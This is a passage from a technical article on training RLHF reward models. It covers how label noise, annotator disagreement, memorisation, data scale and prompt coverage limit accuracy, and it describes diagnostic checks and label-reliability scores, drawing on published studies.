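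Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is third. With illustrative numbers, 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because B's advantage over C is easy to see and A's is not. If each comparison is equally common, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. It fits all three comparisons with one score per answer, so B's large win over C raises its score above A's.

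Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. Patterns that no single set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the measured variation, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. The excess was statistically significant, but the estimated loss of fit was only 0.0013 bits per comparison. Xing notes that combining votes from different prompts and people could cause the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that inattention was responsible. The analysis also covers only average preferences between models, and the effect could be larger for individual answers.

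A developer can also create bias when selecting pairs. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by average signed margin and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. This is strong evidence that the lowest groups contain labels that contradict the rest of the data. In the running example, a model trained only on the 7,500 minority votes from leaning pairs would also learn the wrong ranking, but in the full data set three times as many majority votes outweigh them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much harm the labels in the lowest groups do when mixed with the rest.

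### Seeing the same labels again

Noise averages out only if each label is a new, independent vote. This is true during the first pass through the data, but the second pass reuses the same votes. If a pair is a toss-up and its only annotator chose A, the gradient on that pair is $q - 1$ every time, which pushes A's score up relative to B's. A large model can keep widening the margin by using some detail peculiar to the pair. It then memorises the vote and learns little that applies to other pairs.

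Developers can detect this from the training loss. In the running example, a reward model that predicted every human split exactly would have an average log loss of about 0.41. If the loss on the training pairs falls well below that, the model must be fitting individual votes, because learning general patterns in people's preferences can't bring the loss lower. With real data, developers don't know this level exactly, but they can watch for a training loss that keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs rises.

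Memorisation takes time, so stopping training early can prevent some of it. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on each HH-RLHF pair over repeated passes. Most pairs settled at a low, steady loss. Others kept a high loss because the model's predictions continued to contradict their labels. The loss on a third group fluctuated, with predictions close to random, and when the researchers read these pairs they found many in which people would struggle to tell the two responses apart. The reward model thus learned patterns shared by many pairs more easily than exceptions.

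Models can overfit clear pairs too. When Wang and colleagues trained on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the largest signed margins, the training loss fell quickly to near zero while the validation loss rose. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns. Almost no labels in that group opposed the majority, so there was little to stop the model's margins from growing. Ambiguous pairs can help because some of their labels go against cues that would otherwise seem to always predict the preferred response.

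A simple precaution is to train on each label only once. The WorldPM team trained on about 15 million pairs in a single pass. A developer with 100,000 pairs may need more passes, and then has to check after each pass whether held-out loss is still falling.

### A theory and simulation of unclear preferences

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical argument for clear comparisons. They measure regret, the true reward that is lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the best one. They assume that for only a limited share of prompts is the best answer's chance of beating an alternative within $t$ of 50%. The limit is

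$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $c$ is a constant and a larger $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, means that close contests are rarer. If $E$ is the squared error of the estimated rewards, regret is at most a constant times

$$E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

Ignoring constants, an $E$ of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0, about 0.03 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and close to 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The bound falls as $\alpha$ rises because a small scoring error can change which answer wins only when the two answers were close, so few choices change if few prompts have close answers.

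This doesn't imply that deleting close pairs from the training data will reduce regret. The assumption is about the prompts the reward model is given and the answers it has to choose between, and the policy will still write similar answers after the close pairs are deleted.

Another part of the theory favours close comparisons. The bound on $E$ loosens as the smallest value of $q(1-q)$ over the range of true rewards falls. That value is 0.197 if score differences reach 1 and 0.045 if they reach 3, which alone makes the second bound more than four times as loose. Lopsided votes give little information about the exact size of a difference for the same reason.

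Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation. Each prompt consisted of ten random numbers and had two possible answers, and a fixed formula gave the true rewards. They trained a small neural network on 16,384 comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of these comparisons, then measured regret on a clean test set. Regret rose and varied more between runs as the share of replaced probabilities grew. The same happened with two other reward formulas. They concluded that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples.

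The simulation shows that uninformative labels do damage, but it is weak evidence for removing naturally close pairs. The researchers chose which probabilities to replace without regard to the true rewards, so a pair with an obvious winner could be wrongly labeled as close, with a probability of 0.45. Because the replacement values average 0.5, replacing 80% of the probabilities has the same effect on the labels as randomly flipping 40% of them. The simulation therefore measures the damage from random noise, which shrinks margins without reversing them.

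It also didn't include a model trained after filtering. If someone could identify every replaced pair, deleting them would help a lot. With 80% replaced, the remaining fifth would carry about five times as much information about small score differences as the full set. But developers with real data don't know which pairs are corrupted, and a filter that removes pairs with small margins would also remove those whose near-even predictions are correct.

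### Larger batches

Training usually averages the gradients from a batch of pairs before each update. Making the batch 40 times as large divides the variance of that average by 40 and its standard deviation by about 6.3. If noisy gradients limit a reward model, a larger batch should help.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports increasing the batch size from 256 pairs in early experiments to 10,240 in the final training runs. The larger batches saved about 35% of the training compute but didn't change final performance, which suggests that gradient variance wasn't limiting accuracy.

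The result only suggests this, because the developers changed the learning-rate schedule at the same time. They reduced the learning rate steadily with small batches and kept it constant with large ones. Smaller steps towards the end of training also average out noise, since each label moves the weights less and the final model reflects many batches. The early, small-batch runs may therefore have already averaged out most of the variance. The developers had also curated their data carefully, so the result may not apply to a dataset with many more contradictory labels.

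The WorldPM experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained for 256 updates at batch sizes from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, and performance kept improving as the batches grew. They attribute the gain to more accurate estimates of the loss. But the run with the smallest batches used 640,000 pairs in total and the run with the largest used about 10 million, so the extra data could explain the improvement. A cleaner test would vary the batch size while keeping the pairs and the number of passes the same, and would tune the learning rate for each batch size.

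## Finding out why accuracy has stopped rising

When a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs levels off, the model may still be improving. Held-out labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of close calls and mistakes, and no model can predict all of them. If the model has stopped improving, the training labels may be too noisy, the pairs too few, the model too small or the prompts too narrow. These problems need different remedies, and choosing the wrong one can be expensive. For example, buying another 100,000 training labels won't raise measured accuracy much if the held-out labels are too noisy to show the improvement.

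### The accuracy ceiling

For each pair, let $m$ be the share of people who choose the more popular answer. A reward model's input doesn't identify the annotator who supplied the label, so the model is most accurate when it always scores the more popular answer higher. It then matches the label with probability $m$. The accuracy ceiling $C$ is the average of $m$ over all pairs.

The agreement rate $a$ limits how high or low this average can be. Write $m = \tfrac{1}{2} + u$, with $u$ between 0 and ½. Two annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2u^2$, so averaging over pairs gives

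$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{E}[u], \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{E}[u^2].$$

Since $u$ is at most ½, $2u^2$ is at most $u$, and so $a \le C$. The square of an average is also never more than the average of the squares, so $\mathrm{E}[u] \le \sqrt{\mathrm{E}[u^2]} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2a-1}$. Together,

$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 73% therefore allows a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if every pair is either unanimous or a toss-up. It is highest when the majority is the same size on every pair. In the running example of 100,000 pairs, the agreement rate is 74%, which allows 74% to 85%, and the actual ceiling is

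$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 80\%.$$

When annotators are drawn from one population, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is at least as high as the rate at which they agree with each other. A second annotator is a poor predictor of the first because, on a leaning pair, they choose the less popular answer a quarter of the time, which a good reward model wouldn't do. Researchers have often treated agreement as the upper limit instead. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

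*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at almost the same rate, 72.6%. That level of agreement allows an accuracy ceiling of up to 84%, so the models may not have reached their limit. Their accuracy was 69.6% on labellers whose data they hadn't seen, so most of what they had learned also applied to other labellers.

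OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence that a reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other. On one set of comparisons, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller 70.8% of the time. The majority vote of at least three other labellers agreed with a labeller 74.4% of the time. These figures have standard errors of about two points, so the ranking isn't certain, but the reward model probably hadn't reached the highest accuracy these labels allowed.

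A developer can use the same method. In the running example, the majority of three votes would match a fourth person's choice 77% of the time, so the ceiling is at least 77%. Collecting five labels per pair also narrows the range, because the share of 3–2 splits depends on how unevenly agreement is spread over the pairs. Combining the 74% agreement rate with the 24% of pairs that split 3–2 puts the ceiling between 78% and 83%, before allowing for sampling error. Three labels per pair make the agreement rate more precise but don't otherwise narrow the range, since the chance that all three agree depends on the same average, $\mathrm{E}[u^2]$, as the agreement rate.

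Averaging the majority's share of the votes on each pair overestimates the ceiling when each pair has few votes. Three people judging a toss-up must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the majority's share averages 75% even though opinion is evenly divided. In the running example, this method would give a ceiling of 87% instead of the true 80%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines a related bias in emotion labelling, where estimating uncertainty from a few annotations per item distorts the estimated ceiling.

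The ceiling limits only how well a model can predict labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that, when a true answer exists, annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is. The average agreement includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With many annotators and 73% agreement, this limit is about 85%. A model could therefore recognise the better answer more often than its annotators do and still lose points whenever it contradicts their labels.

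### Progress that the test set hides

Suppose a fault flips a share $\epsilon$ of the test labels at random. A model whose true accuracy is $t$ will then have a measured accuracy of

$$t(1-\epsilon) + (1-t)\epsilon = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,t.$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped, a true rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 68% to 74%. The developer sees a gain of six points instead of ten, and the better model still looks mediocre.

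Smaller gains are easy to miss altogether. A true gain of two points is measured as 1.2. If the old and new models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, the developer needs about 2,700 pairs for a gain of 1.2 points to exceed its 95% margin of error. With clean labels, the measured gain would be the full two points, and about 960 pairs would be enough.

Real noise varies from pair to pair. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to draw more disagreement. This makes the problem worse, because a partly trained reward model usually has the most left to learn on those same pairs. When a model gets better at picking the popular answer, the measured accuracy gain is only $2m-1$ times the true gain. That factor is 0.9 on clear pairs, 0.5 on leaning pairs and zero on toss-ups.

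For example, suppose a reward model picks the popular answer on 98% of the clear pairs and 70% of the leaning ones. Its measured accuracy against single labels over the whole test set is 74.6%, almost the same as the agreement rate. More training raises its accuracy on leaning pairs to 90%. Its true accuracy on all the pairs that have a majority rises from 87.5% to 95%, but its measured accuracy rises only to 77.6%.

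The remedy is to collect more votes on the test pairs. On pairs with a majority, a perfect reward model would match 87.5% of single labels but 96% of five-vote majorities. In OpenAI's summarisation work, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Someone also needs to fact-check a sample of the pairs, because more votes can't correct mistakes that most annotators share.

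Stiennon and colleagues used a cheaper method when choosing between reward models. Their labellers rated their confidence in each choice, and the researchers kept only the validation labels above a confidence threshold. They set each labeller's threshold at the level where they expected 80% agreement with their own judgments. This filtering makes the test less noisy but also removes many close comparisons, so a model could improve on those without the developer noticing.

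### Accuracy by stated strength

Overall accuracy also depends on how many close pairs the test set contains. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open language models, Meta asked annotators to grade the strength of each preference on four levels. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then reported their accuracy at each level.

| Stated strength | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs | Safety model, helpfulness pairs |
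|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% | 56.2% |

The safety model averaged only 64.5% accuracy, but it ranked 94.3% of the clearest safety pairs correctly. Meta argued that accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model. Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy at all is a separate question.

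Label noise could explain the decline from one level to the next, since Meta found that annotators also agreed less on similar answers. But small differences are also harder for a model to learn. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs the agreement rate at each level. If annotators agree on 62.5% of "slightly better" pairs, for example, the accuracy ceiling for those pairs is between 62.5% and 75%, so a model at 61% can still improve.

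Noisy test labels can't explain the failure in the last column. On helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better", the safety model scored 64.6%, while the helpfulness model scored 80.7% on the same pairs, so at least 80.7% of the labels were predictable. The two models differed mainly in their training data.

The mix of preference strengths can also differ between test sets, which can change the average accuracy even if the model stays the same. Given the helpfulness model's accuracy at each level, its average would be 66% on a test set with equal numbers of pairs at each level. The average would fall to 62% if 10% of pairs were "significantly better", 20% were "better" and the rest were divided equally between the two weakest levels.

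A shift of this kind is likely when a developer keeps collecting comparisons from an improving policy. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the reward model agreed with labellers 70.8% of the time on summaries from a small supervised model, but 62.3% of the time on summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on the second set (60.4%, compared with 68.6% on the first), so those comparisons were probably harder, although the 60.4% has a standard error of almost six points.

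But *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can also degrade quickly on answers from an updated policy, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning. If accuracy falls on new pairs while annotators agree as often as before, the reward model is more likely to be the problem.

### More data or a larger model

Early work found steady but small gains from scale. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. A year later, OpenAI ran a similar test for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web. For its helpfulness data, Anthropic fitted a formula in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

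$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \ln\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \ln\frac{D}{8 \times 10^4},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each doubling added, reading Anthropic's logarithms as natural ones.

| Source | Doubling the comparisons | Doubling the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | +1.1 | +1.8 |
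| *WebGPT* | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | +1.0 | +0.5 |

For summaries, a larger model helped more than additional data, while for web answers and helpfulness, additional data helped more. Anthropic also found that its formula didn't carry over to the summarisation data. A developer therefore can't use these figures to choose between a larger model and more data, but can use them to get a rough idea of the gain to expect. Going from 100,000 pairs to 200,000 might add only a point or two, which a test set of 1,000 noisy labels could easily miss. In 2023, the accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising with more than a million of the company's own comparisons.

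Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested a much wider range of dataset sizes in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and scored its choice with the large model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The trend persisted when they sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels.

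Under that formula, accuracy never stops improving, but on an ordinary graph it seems to have stopped. Adding 1,000 pairs to 100,000 improves accuracy about 1% as much as adding them to the first 1,000. Doubling the data is a fairer comparison, and doubling 100,000 pairs still gives almost four fifths of the improvement from doubling 1,000. A developer should therefore plot accuracy against the logarithm of the number of pairs.

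The experiment doesn't establish whether human data would give the same results, since a reward model supplied the labels and the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the number of prompts rose with the size of the training set, from two to 1,000.

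Drawing a learning curve requires no new labels. The developer trains on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the pairs, selecting whole prompts at random, and repeats each run with several random seeds. Repeating runs matters because Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the initial weights of the scoring layer affected results. They trained with three to ten seeds per model and kept the one that did best on part of the validation set. For a learning curve, averaging the results across seeds is better, because the best result partly reflects luck rather than the amount of data.

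The number of pairs can also overstate how much independent evidence there is. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which OpenAI turned into 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy. Cleaner labels wouldn't have been the right remedy, because this kind of plateau comes from the training procedure.

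A developer can test whether model size is limiting accuracy by training a larger model on the same pairs. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a prompted language model with 235 billion parameters chose the better answer 69.77% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 8 billion parameters (69.97%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only the smaller model had been trained specifically to score answers.

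The choice of test affects whether scale appears to help. In Wang and colleagues' WorldPM experiments, with models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, results on tests of deceptive answers improved steadily with data and model size. Results on tests with well-defined correct answers improved once models were large enough. Results on tests of subjective preferences, which relied on a limited number of human or AI judges, showed no scaling trend, so a developer who used only those tests would have seen a plateau.

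### When the prompts don't match

A few thousand preference pairs from the right source can produce a more accurate reward model than many times as many from elsewhere. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a reward model trained on 5,000 of the researchers' own comparisons scored 73.4% on their validation set, while the same model trained on 90,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data scored only 68.6% on that set. The model trained on the researchers' data scored only 61.9% on OpenAI's test set. Both datasets compared summaries, so a developer can't assume that data for the same task will transfer.

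Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found similar mismatches across public datasets. Training on more pairs from the same dataset often failed to improve RewardBench results and sometimes made them worse. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a better reward model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

A developer can check whether the training prompts are too narrow by measuring accuracy separately for each type of prompt. If the reward model ranks clear pairs correctly on most types but not on medical questions, for example, it probably needs more medical prompts. To test this directly, the developer can collect a few thousand medical pairs and an equal number of extra pairs from the old source, then compare how much each set improves accuracy when added to the training data. If only the medical pairs help, the original prompts were too narrow.

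### Flipping labels on purpose

Deliberately adding noise to the training labels shows how sensitive a reward model is to it. Shen and colleagues did this with four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. After they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of pairs, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their original accuracy. They concluded that performance was unaffected until they flipped 30–40% of the labels.

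That conclusion is too favorable for some of the models. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 70% and keeps 78.9% of that accuracy ends at about 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 95.4%, it would end at about 67%. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. The models trained on UltraFeedback and on votes from Chatbot Arena all kept at least 92% of their accuracy.

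The models' confidence fell much more consistently than their accuracy. As the noise increased, their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, even where accuracy barely changed. This fits the earlier calculation that random flips shrink margins but keep their order. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes narrowed from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident. A model's margins can therefore become less informative while its accuracy remains high, which is a problem for anyone who plans to filter by margin.

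Redundant data may explain why accuracy held up. With 30% of labels flipped, each label carries at most about a sixth as much information about which answer people prefer. But HH-RLHF models reached 95% of their full accuracy with only 10–25% of the data, so a large dataset can lose much of its information before accuracy falls far, though accuracy would fall sooner with a smaller one.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on noisy versions of HelpSteer2 and tested it on clean labels. Shifting the graded labels left average accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Random labels lowered accuracy further, but gradually, and it reached about 50% only when every label was random. Safety accuracy stayed at 74% or higher in every condition except that one, which suggests that the average can hide large differences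 between types of prompt.

A developer can use flips to estimate what cleaning might achieve. If random errors already affect a share $\epsilon_0$ of the labels and the developer flips another share $\epsilon$, the average preference towards the better answer shrinks by a factor of

$$(1-2\epsilon_0)(1-2\epsilon).$$

Flipping a random 10% of the labels reduces the remaining signal by a fifth. If that barely changes accuracy on a clean test set, removing a similar amount of existing random noise probably won't help much either. If accuracy drops sharply, cleaner labels or more data should help.

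This reasoning applies only to random errors. A model may learn a consistent error, such as a preference for dead links, so well that extra flips do little harm. Errors concentrated on close pairs also behave differently from errors spread over the whole set. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reward models trained on summaries with low annotator agreement did clearly worse than the others, but a mix of agreement levels gave the highest test accuracy. A more direct test is to carefully relabel several thousand training pairs, then train one model on those pairs with the old labels and another with the new labels.

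### Which check to run first

The relabelled test set should come first, because the other checks are hard to interpret without it. Learning curves and label flips then need only computing time. Accuracy may have stopped rising for more than one reason, and a flat learning curve is particularly ambiguous, as Skywork-Reward-V2 found with uncurated data.

| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
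| Collect five votes on each test pair, with expert checks on a sample | Accuracy against the majority still rises while accuracy against single labels is flat | Noisy test labels are hiding progress |
| | Both are flat, well below the ceiling | The problem is in training |
| Train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the pairs | The last doubling still helps | More data of the same kind should help |
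| | The curve is flat | Suspect narrow prompts, consistent label errors or a small model |
| Train a larger model on the same pairs | Accuracy rises on the relabelled test set | The old model was too small |
| Break down accuracy by type of prompt | Clear pairs of one type score badly | Training prompts are too narrow, or labels of that type are wrong |
| Flip 10%, 20% and 30% of training labels | Accuracy hardly changes at 10% | Random label noise is probably not the main limit, but consistent errors may be |
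| | Accuracy drops sharply at 10% | Cleaner labels or more votes should help |
| Break down accuracy and agreement by stated strength | Only close pairs score badly, and annotators often disagree on them | The model may be near the ceiling on those pairs |
| | Pairs marked "much better" also score badly | Look for wrong labels, missing prompt types or a weak model |

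## Scoring how far each label can be trusted

If the checks suggest that the training labels are noisy, the developer has to decide which labels to distrust. Relabelling all 100,000 pairs would cost as much as a new dataset. The usual alternative is to give each label a reliability score and act on the labels that score lowest. The scores differ in the resources they need and in the errors they miss.

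| Score | Cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model's margin | Scoring each answer once | Labels the model has memorised, and mistakes most annotators share |
| Mean and spread over several models | One training run per model | The same, apart from those due to luck in a single run |
| Stated strength | Almost nothing if collected with the label | Confident mistakes |
| Repeated human votes | One more label per vote | Mistakes most annotators share |
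| An AI judge | One or two model calls per pair | Labels that are wrong in a way the judge likes |
| Training loss early in a run | Keeping a log | Wrong labels that follow a pattern |

### What the scores pick up

Random label noise shrinks margins. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16.3% of HH-RLHF labels halved the average margin of DeBERTa, a small model, and swapping 32.6% halved that of a 2-billion-parameter model. A fixed threshold, such as dropping every pair below 0.5, can therefore remove more pairs from noisier data even if the ranking of pairs by margin hasn't changed. Setting the threshold as a percentage of pairs is safer. Margins from very noisy data may also reflect little more than answer length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

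A single model may also separate the pairs poorly. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that margins on HH-RLHF clustered around zero. When they had GPT-4 grade a subset of the pairs on a four-level scale, its grades were spread widely.

Annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer are easy to collect and give some indication of how far to trust each label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" comparisons to test models, because people had often failed to repeat their slight preferences. But an annotator who doesn't check an answer's links may sincerely mark it "much better" even though one of them is dead.

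Repeated votes measure disagreement directly. Five votes per pair would take 400,000 extra labels in the running example, and the estimate would still be rough, because when a pair is a toss-up, five people will split 5–0 or 4–1 in 38% of cases, which looks like a consensus.

An AI judge costs far less, but its verdicts on subjective pairs depend heavily on which judge the developer picks. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 AI judges and found that any two agreed, on average, on 74.0% of about 50,000 pairs, but on only 49.8% of the 11,524 pairs selected as subjective. Developers can also ask several judges, but this adds little if the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how strongly judges' errors are correlated, along with how often a verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

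Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, got better results from removing pairs when most of six public reward models contradicted the label than from removing pairs when a single judge, GPT-4o, did. They attribute this to pairs in which both answers are harmful. GPT-4o has to pick one answer, so it keeps about half of these pairs, whereas the six models' votes are mixed and, they say, remove more. But if the six models voted at random, four or more would contradict the label only 34% of the time, so they would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o.

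A better explanation may be that the committee was finding poor prompts. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs it had marked as unreliable, many of the prompts were vague questions or just greetings. So a low score can mean that the prompt is poor even if the label is right. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they couldn't measure how many errors either method missed.

Early training loss works as a score because networks often learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) shows this with small networks and randomly corrupted labels. With 20% of labels corrupted, the networks still predicted the original label for 96% of the corrupted samples after five passes through the data, but after 200 passes they had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. The period before memorisation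 may be much shorter for reward models. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model of that name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on the second pass.

Networks don't always learn the right labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first. Each update used the whole training set, which reward-model training rarely does, so the result may not carry over. It is still a reason to check early losses against some relabelled pairs before relying on the losses.

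### Ten models vote on HH-RLHF

For the ten-model average in *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues started every reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter language model and used the same HH-RLHF training pairs, in different random orders. If $d_{i,m}$ is model $m$'s signed margin on pair $i$, and $M$ is the number of models, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}.$$

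The ten models' mean margin was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so together they matched about 75% of the labels. This does not show that a quarter of HH-RLHF is mislabelled. Qin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model was 71.7% accurate on HH-RLHF test pairs, so it had negative margins on about 28% of them.

A human survey suggests that fewer than a quarter of the labels are wrong. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 100 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The people checking them judged 69 labels correct, 13 wrong and 18 pairs tied. A good scorer would give negative margins to the 13 wrong labels and, by chance, to about half of the ties, or 22% of pairs in all. A negative mean margin on a quarter of the pairs is therefore compatible with a mislabelling rate of about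 13%, although with a sample of only 100, that rate is uncertain by several percentage points either way.

Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation across models was largest for the pairs with the highest and lowest means, rather than for close calls. It was 0.22 for the ambiguous pair about a running routine, 0.75 for the mislabelled pair about studying, and 0.99 for the refusal to give out a singer's address. Dropping the pairs with the largest standard deviations would therefore remove many of the clearest ones. The mean divided by the standard deviation is more useful, because it indicates whether the models agree on the sign. For the studying pair, the mean is almost eight standard deviations below zero.

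All ten models learned from the same labels, so the spread mostly reflects the order of training. If the labels contain a consistent error, all ten models can learn it and the spread will be small.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the models hadn't trained on. They sorted these pairs by mean margin, split them into groups of 500, and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the original labels in each group.

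| Validation pairs | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| 500 with the highest means | 0.956 |
| 500 with means near zero | 0.544 |
| 500 with the lowest means | 0.164 |

This is good evidence that the mean carries information about labels. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the pairs were held out. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share preferences that the annotators didn't have, such as for thorough answers. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (93%). However, those figures come from comparing the answers of trained policies, which may be easier to judge than HH-RLHF pairs. On those pairs, Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

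### Training on one tenth at a time

In the experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues ranked the training pairs by the same mean margins and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest fifth of the pairs did worse than chance, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the best model was not the one trained on the top tenth.

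These groups came from models scoring their own training data. Training on a pair tends to push its margin towards the recorded label, so self-scoring mainly makes bad labels harder to detect. The effect was probably small here, because Wang and colleagues trained for one pass, during which accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together. If anything, models that hadn't trained on the pairs would have scored more labels below zero.

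Self-scoring may matter more for the pairs with the highest margins. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models memorise high-margin pairs first. Some pairs in the top tenth may therefore rank there because the models quickly picked up a simple cue, which would help explain why that group wasn't the best to train on.

A bigger concern is that Wang and colleagues used a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, so labels that GPT-4 disagreed with counted against a group even if people would have supported them. The choice of validation labels changed results elsewhere in the paper. When scored against the original human labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak than training with flipped or smoothed labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the noise in those labels. That is plausible, but it depends on GPT-4 being right where it disagrees with the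 human labels.

The way the labels were selected also guarantees much of the result. A reward model trained on labels picked for contradicting the rest of the data should learn roughly the opposite preferences, even if each label is an honest minority vote.

Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures by training on growing shares of the data. When they started with the lowest-ranked pairs, it took a substantial amount of good data to overcome the damage. When they started with the highest-ranked pairs, validation accuracy held steady through training as long as the share included no pairs they considered wrong. The bad pairs thus did some harm even when mixed with good ones, but neither series shows how much. Measuring that would require comparing a model trained on everything except the lowest fifth with one trained on everything except a random fifth.

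### Signed and absolute filters

Confidence filtering removes pairs whose score falls below a threshold, and its effect depends on whether the score is absolute or signed. The table applies both kinds of filter to the running example, assuming a perfect scorer. The absolute filter drops the 20,000 pairs with margins closest to zero, and the signed filter drops every pair with a negative margin. Each cell gives the number of pairs left and how their labels divide between the more and the less popular answer.

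| Kind of pair | Before filtering | After the absolute filter | After the signed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
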